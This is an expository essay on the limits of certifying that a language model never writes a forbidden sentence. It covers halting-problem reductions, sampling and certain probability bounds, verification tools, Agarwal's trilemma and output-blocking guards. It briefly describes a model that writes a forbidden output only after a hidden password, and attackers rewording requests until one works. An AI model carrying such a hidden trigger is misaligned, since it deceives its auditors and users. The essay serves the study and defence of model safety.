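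This is of little use to a developer, because the probability may be extremely small. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the lowest score is never more than 40 below the highest. Each token then has a probability of at least e^(−40)/100,000, or about 4 × 10^−23, so the probability of a ten-token sentence is guaranteed only to be at least about 10^−224.

### When "never" can be true again

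Programmers often restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to do this. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, gives the rest a probability of 0 and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling does the same with the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two, at about 0.71 and 0.29, and top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first three. Greedy decoding is top-k with k = 1. A programmer can also mask a token by setting its score to minus infinity, which enforces a ban on the token instead of predicting whether the model will produce it.

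With any of these methods, the model can output F only if the method keeps each of F's tokens at the step where it is needed. Whether it does depends on what the model has computed, so the reduction works again. For example, a version of L(T,x) could give the script's next token a probability of 0.99 and share the remaining 0.01 among all the others. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 then removes every token except the script's, so the model simulates T exactly.

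Top-k sampling with k = 2 or more always leaves several tokens to choose from, but a programmer can make them interchangeable. L(T,x) uses the text only to count T's steps, so the programmer can fill the top k with harmless words until T has halted and include F's tokens only after that. F then has a positive probability if and only if T halts.

Rounding also produces probabilities of zero. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 10^−45, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly 0. In the 16-bit half-precision format, a difference of about 17 is enough.

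A random number generator that starts from a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2^64 different sequences, or about 2 × 10^19, so a prompt can lead to at most that many different texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 texts of ten tokens, so almost none of them can begin a response to that prompt.

### Asking for a probability

A developer can instead ask how probable it is that a model will ever emit F. This is no easier to answer, because for an exact simulator the probability is either 0 or 1. Suppose an algorithm could give a valid upper bound on this probability for every model, and the bound was below 1 whenever the model was safe. For L(T,x), a bound below 1 would prove that T runs forever, and a bound of 1 would prove that T halts. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. An algorithm whose estimates are always within 0.4 of the true probability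 can't exist either, because it could also tell 0 from 1.

Lower bounds are easier to get. A certifier can explore longer and longer texts and add up the probabilities of those that contain F. The total never exceeds the true probability and gets as close to it as we like, but the certifier can't compute the remaining gap.

### A coin toss before every step

A small change to the simulator makes an upper bound possible. Before each step of T, the model now outputs the end token with probability ½. Otherwise it writes the status sentence for the next step, and if T halts at that step, it writes F.

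If T halts at step t, the model writes F with probability 2^−t, because it must first get through t coin tosses without stopping. If T runs forever, the probability is 0. The probability is therefore 1/64 for the two-state machine that halts after six steps and 0 for the version with the changed rule.

No algorithm can always determine whether this probability is zero, because such an algorithm would decide halting. But a certifier can approximate the probability to within 10^−12 for any T by simulating T for 40 steps. If T halts at step t, the probability is exactly 2^−t. If T is still running after 40 steps, the model would have to get through at least 41 tosses to write F, so the probability is between 0 and 2^−41, or about 4.5 × 10^−13.

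If a machine searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the certifier can guarantee that the output's probability is below 10^−12 without knowing whether the conjecture is true. The five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps gives a probability of roughly 10^−14,200,000, which is positive but too small to matter to anyone who deploys a model. For this family of models, the only thing the certifier can't determine in general is whether a negligible probability is exactly zero.

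A similar difficulty can arise at any other sharp threshold, because approximations may never show which side of it a probability is on. A developer can avoid this by using two thresholds, for example by requiring a certifier to approve models whose probability of producing the output is below 10^−9 and reject those above 2 × 10^−9, with either answer acceptable in between. The certifier then only has to approximate the probability to within 0.5 × 10^−9 and compare the result with 1.5 × 10^−9.

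### Models that stop with probability 1

The coin toss helps because it makes long runs improbable. The same approach works for any model that we know stops with probability 1, provided we can calculate its next-token probabilities to any precision. A certifier goes through the possible texts in order of length and keeps three totals:

- the probability of texts that contain F
- the probability of texts that have ended without F
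- the probability of texts that are still unfinished and don't contain F.

These totals add up to 1. The probability of F is at least the total for texts that contain F, and at most that total plus the total for unfinished texts. If the model stops with probability 1, the unfinished total shrinks towards 0, so the certifier can continue until that total falls below any chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove a convergence theorem of this kind for their own program.

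If a model may run forever, the bounds are still valid but may never meet. In the example from Cotterell and colleagues, a coin that first lands on heads produces H forever. Suppose the forbidden string is HT. It can't appear, because only H can follow an H, but the unfinished total never falls below ½. A certifier that only adds up probabilities would therefore report a range from 0 to at least ½ however long it ran.

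A length cap guarantees that the unfinished total reaches 0. Softmax also guarantees that the model stops with probability 1 if its scores stay within a fixed range, because the probability of the end token then never falls below some positive number. For a transformer with such scores, the probability of F is therefore computable to any precision, even without a length cap. But this guarantee can be very weak, because with the figures used above, the end token might have a probability of only 4 × 10^−23 at each step. A programmer can strengthen it by making the loop stop with probability 1/1,000 after every token, which puts the chance of a run longer than 28,000 tokens below 10^−12.

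### Recurrent networks with softmax

Some recurrent networks have scores with no fixed range. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) studied networks that can count without limit in their internal state and use softmax for their output. Their paper, *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, is a preprint of the 2018 work that Cotterell and colleagues describe. These networks give every string a positive probability. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage, because designers of language models often use smoothing to remove zero probabilities anyway.

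The paper's main example is a network that can write only the letter a. The network simulates a Turing machine T at a rate of one step per letter. While T is running, the letter's score goes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the end token's score goes −1, −2, −3 and so on. The probability that the text ends at each step therefore falls quickly, from about 0.12 to 0.018 and then 0.0025. If T runs forever, the probability that the text ever ends is about 0.14. If T halts, the network starts to raise the end token's score faster than the letter's, and the text ends with probability 1.

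Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every network of this kind, whether all the probability falls on finite texts. We needed to know this to be sure that the bounds would meet.

The same network shows why no algorithm can always find the most probable string. The empty string has a probability just below 0.12 whether or not T halts. If T runs forever, no string is more probable. If T halts after t steps, the end token's score catches up with the letter's after 3t + 5 letters, and the string of that length has a probability of at least 0.25. (The printed proof has 3t − 5, which seems to be a sign error.) For the two-state machine that halts after six steps, this string has 23 letters. An algorithm that could determine whether some string has a probability above 0.12 would therefore solve the halting problem.

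A small change to the network gives a similar result for forbidden output. The change puts a forbidden token in the end token's place and gives the real end token a much lower score that keeps falling. The network then writes the forbidden token with a probability of about 0.14 if T runs forever and over 0.99 if T halts. No algorithm can tell these two cases apart for every network, even though softmax makes every probability positive. The difference between 0.14 and 0.99 matters far more than the difference between zero and 10^−12 in the coin-toss example.

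Some restrictions make the search for a probable string decidable. For example, if a network stops with probability 1, an algorithm can determine whether any string has a probability above a given number c. It goes through the strings one by one and adds up their probabilities. If it finds a string above c, the answer is yes. Once the total passes 1 − c without such a string, the answer is no, because the remaining strings together have a probability below c.

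This search may take a very long time. Chen and colleagues prove that no computable function of the network's size limits the length of the most probable string, for the same reason that none limits the busy beaver numbers. If the string's length must be polynomial in the network's size, finding the most probable one is NP-complete. Even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest probability unless P = NP.

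Training doesn't guarantee that a network will stop. Chen and colleagues describe a two-layer recurrent network that still gives endless text a positive probability after gradient-based training has converged.

### Estimating rare outputs by sampling

Developers of language models mostly estimate probabilities by sampling responses and counting the bad ones. This works badly for rare events. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, explain a standard way of calculating the margin of error, the Clopper-Pearson interval. If none of n independent samples is harmful, the upper end of the 95% interval is

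1 − 0.025^(1/n),

or about 3.7/n for large n. A developer would need about 3.7 billion harmless responses to the same prompt to get this below one in a billion. The bound is also only statistical, since an unlucky set of samples can produce one that is too low.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries, harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Safety evaluations often sample only one or a few responses per query, so they would almost certainly miss such outputs.

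The paper uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. The researchers sample from an unsafe model that produces the same kind of harmful output more often than the target model, then correct for the difference in probability. If a harmful response has a probability of one in a million in the target model and one in a hundred in the unsafe one, ten thousand samples from the unsafe model will contain it about 100 times. Each occurrence is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 1/10,000, so the estimate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. The researchers needed 5% as many samples as ordinary sampling would.

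The correction only works for harmful responses that the unsafe model produces. If the target model produces a kind of harmful response that the unsafe model rarely does, a finite set of samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low with nothing to indicate the error.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates how often a model outputs one particular token when the prompts, rather than the responses, are random. Two of its four methods use importance sampling to concentrate on the prompts most likely to produce that token. The other two fit a probability distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary prompts and extrapolate to rare ones. The tests covered only tokens so rare that ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation would find fewer than one example on average.

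### Bounds that are certain

An exhaustive search of possible responses bounds the probability of a harmful response, and the bounds don't depend on which responses happen to be sampled. The responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. When the search finds a harmful branch, it adds that branch's probability to the lower bound, and nothing it finds later can reduce the bound.

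Nazeri and colleagues search this tree selectively. They compare the network's internal values on harmful and harmless responses and use the difference to choose the most promising branches. If the difference is a poor guide, the search finds less, but the lower bound is still valid.

In one experiment with Microsoft's Phi-4, a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed phrases. Only the ten most probable tokens could be sampled at each step, so the probability of a harmful response could have been exactly zero. At a temperature of 0.4, a search that generated 1,000 tokens proved it was at least 3.59 × 10^−34. At a temperature of 1, the lower bound was 2.27 × 10^−14. At 0.2, the search found no harmful responses. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens also found none, and gave an upper bound of about 0.26 on the probability.

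This disproves the claim that the model will never produce such a response to that prompt, but that may not matter in practice. If the true probability were as low as 3.59 × 10^−34, users would almost certainly never see such a response. Wadhwa and colleagues also point out that a lower bound can't show that a model is safe.

Their own program, BEAVER, calculates an upper bound as well. It always extends the most probable unfinished response, and it counts every unresolved response as forbidden in the upper bound. In their toy example, a model answers a request to list files with a shell command, and a rule forbids certain commands, including the one that deletes files. After eight passes through the network, BEAVER has confirmed acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.58 and forbidden ones with a total of 0.09. The probability of a forbidden response is therefore between 0.09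 and 0.42. If the program can reject a response as soon as a forbidden command appears, five passes are enough and the lower bound rises to 0.17.

This is the method of three totals in a more efficient order. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program that extends one unfinished response per pass can resolve every response above a given probability in fewer passes than this. The number of passes depends on how many unfinished responses are that probable. The coin-toss model has only one unfinished response at each length, so 40 steps were enough. If a language model had ten equally likely tokens at each point, it would have 10^32 equally likely responses of 32 tokens.

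The researchers tested five open models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters on leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. They used 300 prompts for each task and limited responses to 16 tokens for the addresses and 32 for the other two. A prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule. On toxic language, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a program that sampled whole responses, with 4.4 times fewer passes. On insecure code, it found only 1.2 times as many. Checking one prompt took about two minutes.

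For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER's average bounds put the probability of toxic language between 68% and 97%, while the sampling program's put it between 5% and 98%. BEAVER's result is strong evidence that these prompts are dangerous for this model, but bounds this wide can't certify a probability below one in a billion. Across the five models, BEAVER left an average of 20% to 40% of the probability unresolved on this task, even with responses of at most 32 tokens.

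The guarantees also depend on the checker that identifies a violation, which for toxic language was a trained classifier. Wadhwa and colleagues call this checker an oracle, but it is an ordinary algorithm. The guarantees require access to the model's next-token probabilities, and the experiments cover only sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1.

Reasoning models give longer responses, so the researchers sampled the reasoning and calculated bounds only for the answer that followed. In 22% of the cases where one model had drafted acceptable code in its reasoning, BEAVER showed that the answer had a more than 10% chance of being insecure. For the other model, the figure was 49%.

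### From one prompt to many

A small probability per prompt can become a large one across a deployment. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing F, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Wadhwa and colleagues extended their bounds to many prompts by sampling. They combined requests for email addresses with adversarial instructions and checked 300 combinations drawn at random. For every model, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of all such combinations were risky. The uncertainty comes only from generalizing from the 300 prompts to all of them, because the bounds for each prompt are certain.

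In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to try to predict how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce a certain response. They calculate the probability of that response for each test prompt, which takes a single pass if the exact wording is fixed. Then they look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

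Jones and colleagues assume that the negative logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast is about 0.002 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 0.017 for the worst in 100,000. In practice, they fit the law to the ten highest values in the test.

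The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst, forecast too low 72% of the time.

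A forecast that is too low about a third of the time is useful for deciding where to test further, but it isn't an upper bound. The deployments in the experiments had at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests, whereas real deployments may have billions of prompts. The method also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, and an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works breaks that assumption.

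## What can be certified about particular models

A sample of prompts can't show that a model will never write F, but a proof about that model could. The halting argument rules out a single procedure that is right about every model, not a proof about one of them. Undecidability doesn't apply to a question about one fixed model, whether the question covers one prompt or all of them, just as it doesn't apply to whether one particular program halts. The developer still has to find the right answer and prove it.

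### Pythagoras' theorem and the CSER reply

No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, makes the same point about programs. Anyone can predict a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, and researchers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system. The centre was disagreeing with many popular summaries of the journal paper *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2021), which took it to mean that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences.

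Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build one that doesn't run every program. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

The best answer to CSER is that a developer may not be free to choose a model that is easy to verify. Unlike mathematicians, who can work on theorems they have some hope of proving, a company has to certify the model its customers want. Many customers want a coding assistant that runs whatever program they give it. A time limit on each program would keep that assistant's behaviour decidable, but not necessarily easy to check.

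CSER also claims that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is plausible for ordinary software, because programmers need to understand their own code. It is less reassuring for neural networks, because training sets their parameters and usually doesn't aim for a network that people can reason about. The performance a developer loses by insisting on a verifiable network has to be measured, and results for image classifiers, described below, suggest that the loss can be large.

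### Certifiers that can output "don't know"

A certifier can approve some models as safe and output "don't know" for the rest. It is sound if every model it approves is safe, and complete if it approves every safe model. For example, a certifier could approve every model whose vocabulary lacks the letters needed to spell F, and output "don't know" for all others. It would be sound, always finish, and approve infinitely many models.

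Every sound certifier also misses infinitely many safe models. Suppose a sound certifier S missed only finitely many. Adding those models to S as a list of approved cases would give a program that approves every safe model and no unsafe one. That program would be a semi-decision procedure for safety, which can't exist. The proof works even if nobody knows which models are on the list.

The missed models also can't all be copies of one safe program that differ only in their comments. An algorithm could recognise those copies, and a programmer could add that algorithm to S in place of the list. The same argument works for any family of safe models that an algorithm can list.

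There is therefore no best sound certifier. A programmer can improve any of them by adding a safe model that it misses, but the improved version will still miss infinitely many safe models. These gaps matter to a developer only if their model is one of those missed.

### A model that searches for its own certificate

The model that runs a verifier on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, which Melo and colleagues use to explain undecidability, can also be adapted to certifiers that output "don't know". Let S be a sound certifier that always finishes. The model Q does the following:

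1. Make a copy of Q's own program.
2. Run S on that copy with an empty prompt.
3. If S outputs "safe", write F and stop.
4. If S outputs "don't know", stop without writing anything.

The first step is possible because, as Melo and colleagues note, a running program can copy its own code from the computer's memory.

If S approved Q, Q would write F, and S would have approved an unsafe model. S is sound, so this can't happen. S must therefore output "don't know", which makes Q stop without writing anything, so Q is safe even though S never approves it.

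Unlike the perfect certifier C, which gave a wrong answer about the model M, S only fails to approve Q and makes no mistake about it. We have just proved that Q is safe, assuming that S is sound, so a second certifier could approve Q, otherwise copy S, and still be sound. But a programmer could then build another safe model that consults the second certifier, and that certifier would fail to approve it for the same reason.

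### A model that searches for a contradiction

Q is hard only for the certifier it contains. There is another model that cannot be certified by any certifier that relies on proofs from the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for almost all of mathematics.

A formal proof is a text that a program can check line by line. The model Z goes through all possible texts in order of length and checks whether each is a valid proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms. If text 1 isn't such a proof, Z writes "Text 1 contains no contradiction." and moves on to text 2. If Z finds such a proof, it writes F.

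If the axioms are consistent, Z writes harmless sentences forever. Most mathematicians believe the axioms are consistent, so they should also believe that Z is safe. But a proof of Z's safety from the axioms would in effect be a proof that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Z is a more direct version of the model built from a small Turing machine whose behaviour set theory can't settle.

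A stronger theory can prove that Z is safe. For example, mathematicians study the extra axiom that a certain very large infinite set exists, which implies that the standard axioms are consistent. A sceptic may doubt this axiom, and the stronger theory can't prove the safety of a model that searches for a contradiction in that theory. Every safe model can be proved safe in some theory, because we could always adopt its safety as an axiom, but we would then need a reason to believe that axiom.

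However, nobody would deploy Z or Q. A sound certifier could approve neither and still be useful if it approved the models that people want.

### Models built from verified parts

Melo and colleagues suggest building models whose safety is known from the start. A developer begins with a finite set of parts that have a proven property and combines them only with operations that preserve it. Every combination then has the property, which gives an infinite family of certified models.

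The simplest example is running time, because a network that always finishes will still always finish after another layer is added. Another example is a classifier that outputs a confidence score for whether a picture shows a cat. Its training labels are all 0 or 1, but it might output 1.3 for an unfamiliar picture. If a final step replaces everything above 1 with 1 and everything below 0 with 0, the output is between 0 and 1 for every possible picture. Proving this doesn't require examining the rest of the network, but the proof also doesn't show that the network can recognise cats.

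Melo and colleagues would force an agent into a final state, or into a small set of states that it never leaves. They suggest a set of about 32 states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

The approach works only for properties that carry over from the parts to the whole, and a ban on a sentence often doesn't. Suppose one model writes only the word "blue" and another writes only "elephant". Neither ever writes "blue elephant", but a program that runs the first and then the second does. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* raises a similar objection about groups of AI agents, which can behave badly together even if each is aligned on its own. An output filter avoids this problem if it checks the combined text.

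An algorithm can list all the models that a given set of parts and operations produces. The list can't include every safe model, for the same reason that a sound certifier can't approve every safe model. Melo and colleagues accept this and want developers to use only models from the list.

### Proving things about a trained network

Neural-network verification tries to prove properties of networks that have already been trained. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it doesn't. A typical set contains every image that differs from a given photo by at most a small amount in each pixel.

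Such a set is far too large to test one image at a time, so a verifier uses the network's parameters to calculate with whole ranges of values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each range from −1 to 1. One layer calculates y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next calculates z = y₁ + y₂.

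The simplest method works out a range for each value in turn. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so the method concludes that z lies between −4 and 4. But z equals 2x₁, so its actual range is −2 to 2. If the condition is that z never exceeds 3, the simple method outputs "unknown" even though the condition holds. A method that tracks how each value depends on the inputs can prove the condition. Both methods are sound, and the second is more complete.

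Real networks also contain nonlinear units. The most common, ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, a verifier can split it into two cases, one where a particular unit's input is positive and one where it isn't. Repeated splitting eventually gives a definite answer, but splitting on 50 units can produce 2^50 cases, or about 10^15.

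Probably no method avoids this growth entirely. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, a 2017 paper on a verifier called Reluplex proved that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or c", is true.

One version of the reduction uses an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause above, the network calculates

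ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable x, it also calculates x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The network adds up all these numbers, and the total is 0 for some input if and only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always determine whether the total can reach 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

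### The current reach of verification tools

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on problems proposed by researchers and companies. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This success rate doesn't apply to networks in general, because the proposers chose problems they thought suitable for a contest.

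These examples give an idea of the scale:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (45 networks) | 13,000 each | The advice to the pilot obeys a rule for every aircraft state in a given range |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The label is correct for every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
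| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays correct if selected pixels change slightly |

The sentence classifier is the closest to a chatbot. It comes from work on two tasks, recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising risky medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30 numbers. They generate rewordings of the sentence, find the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all of them, and use the verifier to check whether the classifier provably gives the right label everywhere in the box. A proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

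None of the problems that Ladner and colleagues describe concerns text that a model writes token by token. The largest network in those problems has 138 million parameters, about a five-hundredth the size of the largest model on which Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, from October 2026, reports that attempts to verify language models still rely mainly on probing and testing. The paper links transformers to an older and better understood type of model, but its algorithm for comparing two models gives only a statistical answer, within a tolerance.

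Memory is one practical limit on certification. In experiments by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, dividing one very wide layer between two processors cut the memory needed per processor from about 27 to 13.5 gigabytes. For deeper networks, the same method gave bounds that were sound but too loose to be useful. Another method gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor but reduced peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

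The tools can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Even a correct tool may prove something slightly different from what the developer needs, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the network itself runs with rounding. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

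The competition also gives some evidence of how much accuracy is lost in making networks verifiable. One group of networks was trained to make proofs easier. When the training aimed to protect against changes of 2/255 per pixel, a network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label was stable for 66.0%. For the same design and changes of 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. About 5% of verification attempts for this group timed out after 1,000 seconds. This supports the reply to CSER, since a company would find it hard to sell a classifier that mislabelled about four images in ten, even if its errors were easier to bound.

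### Soundness, completeness and speed

Agarwal combines these difficulties into a trilemma, arguing that no certifier for alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means that its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the model. Any two of the three are possible. A verifier that splits cases until it finds an answer is not tractable, one that outputs "unknown" is not complete, and one that approves everything is not sound.

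Her first theorem states that a sound and complete certifier can't be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from NP-completeness if P ≠ NP, which almost all theorists believe. Her second theorem states that a sound and tractable certifier can't be complete. Both theorems claim that no certifier has all three properties, but the proof of the second doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

That proof relies on a fast certifier being able to try only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal illustrates it with a model that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The model counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers. A certifier that tries no input in that gap gets the same outputs from both, so it must either approve the misaligned model or reject the aligned one.

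A certifier that can read the model's parameters doesn't have this problem. It compares θ with 0.05, which takes one step and always gives the right answer. Agarwal's definition allows this because the certifier takes the model itself as input, but her proof assumes that the certifier's verdict depends only on the outputs it has been given.

Her experiment shows the difference. She trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. The simple range method proved this for up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for larger parts. It failed on the whole square more because it is crude than because of the second theorem, which is Agarwal's explanation. Each of the 32 units switches on or off along a straight line, and between these lines the network's output is linear. Its lowest value in the square therefore occurs at a corner of the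 square, where two lines cross, or where a line meets the edge. There are at most 4 + 496 + 64 = 564 such points. A certifier that reads the parameters can find them all, evaluate the network at each, and determine whether the output is at least 0.5 everywhere in the square.

Agarwal also claims that the second barrier would remain even if P = NP. But then a certifier that can read the parameters of any ReLU network could decide conditions like this one in polynomial time, so it could be sound, complete and tractable for them. For such certifiers, the trilemma depends only on the first theorem.

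The second theorem applies to an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a company's server. If a model writes F only after a particular ten-token password, the auditor would almost certainly never find the password by trying prompts. This is a reason to give auditors access to the parameters, although reading them doesn't guarantee finding the password.

Agarwal's practical advice is also sound without the second theorem. She wants every safety claim to state which of the three properties it gives up and which inputs it covers. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. OpenAI measured this on its own test prompts, so the figure puts no bound on the model's behavior on other prompts.

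### Whether alignment is "not solvable"

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, from November 2026, argues that alignment can't be solved, citing the undecidability of program properties, the NP-completeness of verification for ReLU networks and Agarwal's two theorems. It concedes that these results describe the worst case and that narrow problems may be solvable. But it defends the worst case as the right standard for general guarantees, because these must also hold in rare and difficult situations.

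The word "general" has two meanings here. A guarantee about one model is general if it covers every prompt, including rare and hostile ones, and developers have good reason to want that. A certifier is general if it works for every model, which a developer with one model to certify doesn't need. Undecidability and NP-hardness limit certifiers that have to work for every model, but they don't rule out a guarantee that covers all inputs to a particular model. For example, the network with 564 points to check has such a guarantee if its output is at least 0.5 at all of them.

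The paper is partly a response to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. One useful system that is proved to be aligned might meet that demand. Showing that the demand can't be met would take a theorem that no useful system can be proved aligned, and the halting problem doesn't imply such a theorem.

The paper also cites Alfonseca and colleagues to argue that monitoring can't reliably detect harm while a system is running. A monitor can avoid the problem in their theorem by blocking every action it can't show to be safe.

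*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes a stronger argument that doesn't depend on computability. Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and the paper argues that the resulting guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model. This applies even to a ban on a single sentence, because a proof that a chatbot will never write "People should settle their arguments with their fists" doesn't stop it from recommending a punch in other words.

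## Blocking the sentence instead of predicting it

A programmer can stop a chatbot from ever showing its users one exact sentence by adding a guard, an algorithm that inspects each output and blocks or passes it. This requires no proof about the chatbot's network, because the guard only has to recognise the forbidden sentence F once the model has written it, whereas a certifier has to predict what the model will write.

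Daley's essay misses this difference. *The hard problem of hard alignment* moves from the result that no alignment oracle exists to the claim that nobody can prevent language models from outputting sentences that advocate violence. The model in its own proof shows why this doesn't follow. Put L(T,x) inside a program W that does the following:

1. Run L(T,x) until it finishes its next sentence, or stop if it has stopped.
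2. If that sentence is F, stop.
3. Otherwise, show the sentence to the user and go back to step 1.

W never shows F, whatever T and x are, and we know this without knowing whether T halts. If L(T,x) is the Goldbach model and it ever finds a counterexample, the text ends. Whether the guard will ever block anything is still undecidable, because it blocks something if and only if T halts.

W is a language model too. It gives the end token probability 1 at the point where L(T,x) would begin F, and otherwise continues as L(T,x) does. This answers a defender of the essay who says that the guard protects the user without changing the model, because L(T,x) still writes F inside W. A certifier could approve every model of this form just by recognising the guard's code.

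Daley's real target is "hard alignment", his term for a guarantee that a system will never violate a policy. He notes that most researchers aim only to reduce the risk, which is sensible for a policy as broad as a ban on advocating violence. The obstacle to guaranteeing compliance with such a policy is recognising the forbidden sentences, which the halting argument doesn't address.

### A filter for one word

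Suppose the policy bans the word "elephant". A finite automaton can enforce the ban. It reads a text one letter at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Here the state is a number from 0 to 8, the length of the longest ending of the text so far that is also a beginning of "elephant". State 8 means the whole word has appeared.

To keep the user from seeing "elephan", the filter holds back any letters that might still turn out to be part of the word. This is what it does with the text "elelephant":

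| Letter read | Letters held back | Letters released |
|---|---|---|
| e | e | none |
| l | el | none |
| e | ele | none |
| l | el | el |
| e | ele | none |
| p | elep | none |
| h | eleph | none |
| a | elepha | none |
| n | elephan | none |
| t | the whole word | none, and the output stops |

After "ele", the banned word needs a p, but the fourth letter is an l. The first e can no longer begin the banned word, but the last two letters, "el", still can, so the filter goes to state 2. If it went back to state 0 at every mismatch, it would miss the word.

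Stopping is also safer than deleting the word and continuing. If a filter deletes "elephant" from "eleelephantphant", the letters on either side join to spell "elephant".

The same method works for any finite list of phrases, and for some rules about context. Amer and colleagues point out that a finite automaton can ban a word except when a certain other word comes straight after it. A developer could ban "shoot" but allow "shoot hoops", and checking the text would take one step per letter.

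### Masking the next token

The filter can also act earlier by masking tokens, which sets their probability to 0 before the model chooses the next token. *CRANE* (2025) mentions avoiding harmful words as one use of this method.

If a forbidden phrase always consisted of the same n tokens, the mask would only have to remove the last of them whenever the previous n − 1 had just appeared. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) uses a mask of this kind to keep reasoning models from getting stuck in loops after researchers have removed some of their parameters. The mask forbids any token that would complete a run of 32 tokens already in the text. This also limits the length of the text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^160 different runs of 32 tokens, and the model can't use any of them twice.

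The same phrase can be made up of different tokens. A model might write "elephant" as one token, as "ele" and "phant", or letter by letter. The word has seven gaps between its letters, so it can be split into tokens in up to 128 ways. It can also be part of a longer token, such as "elephants".

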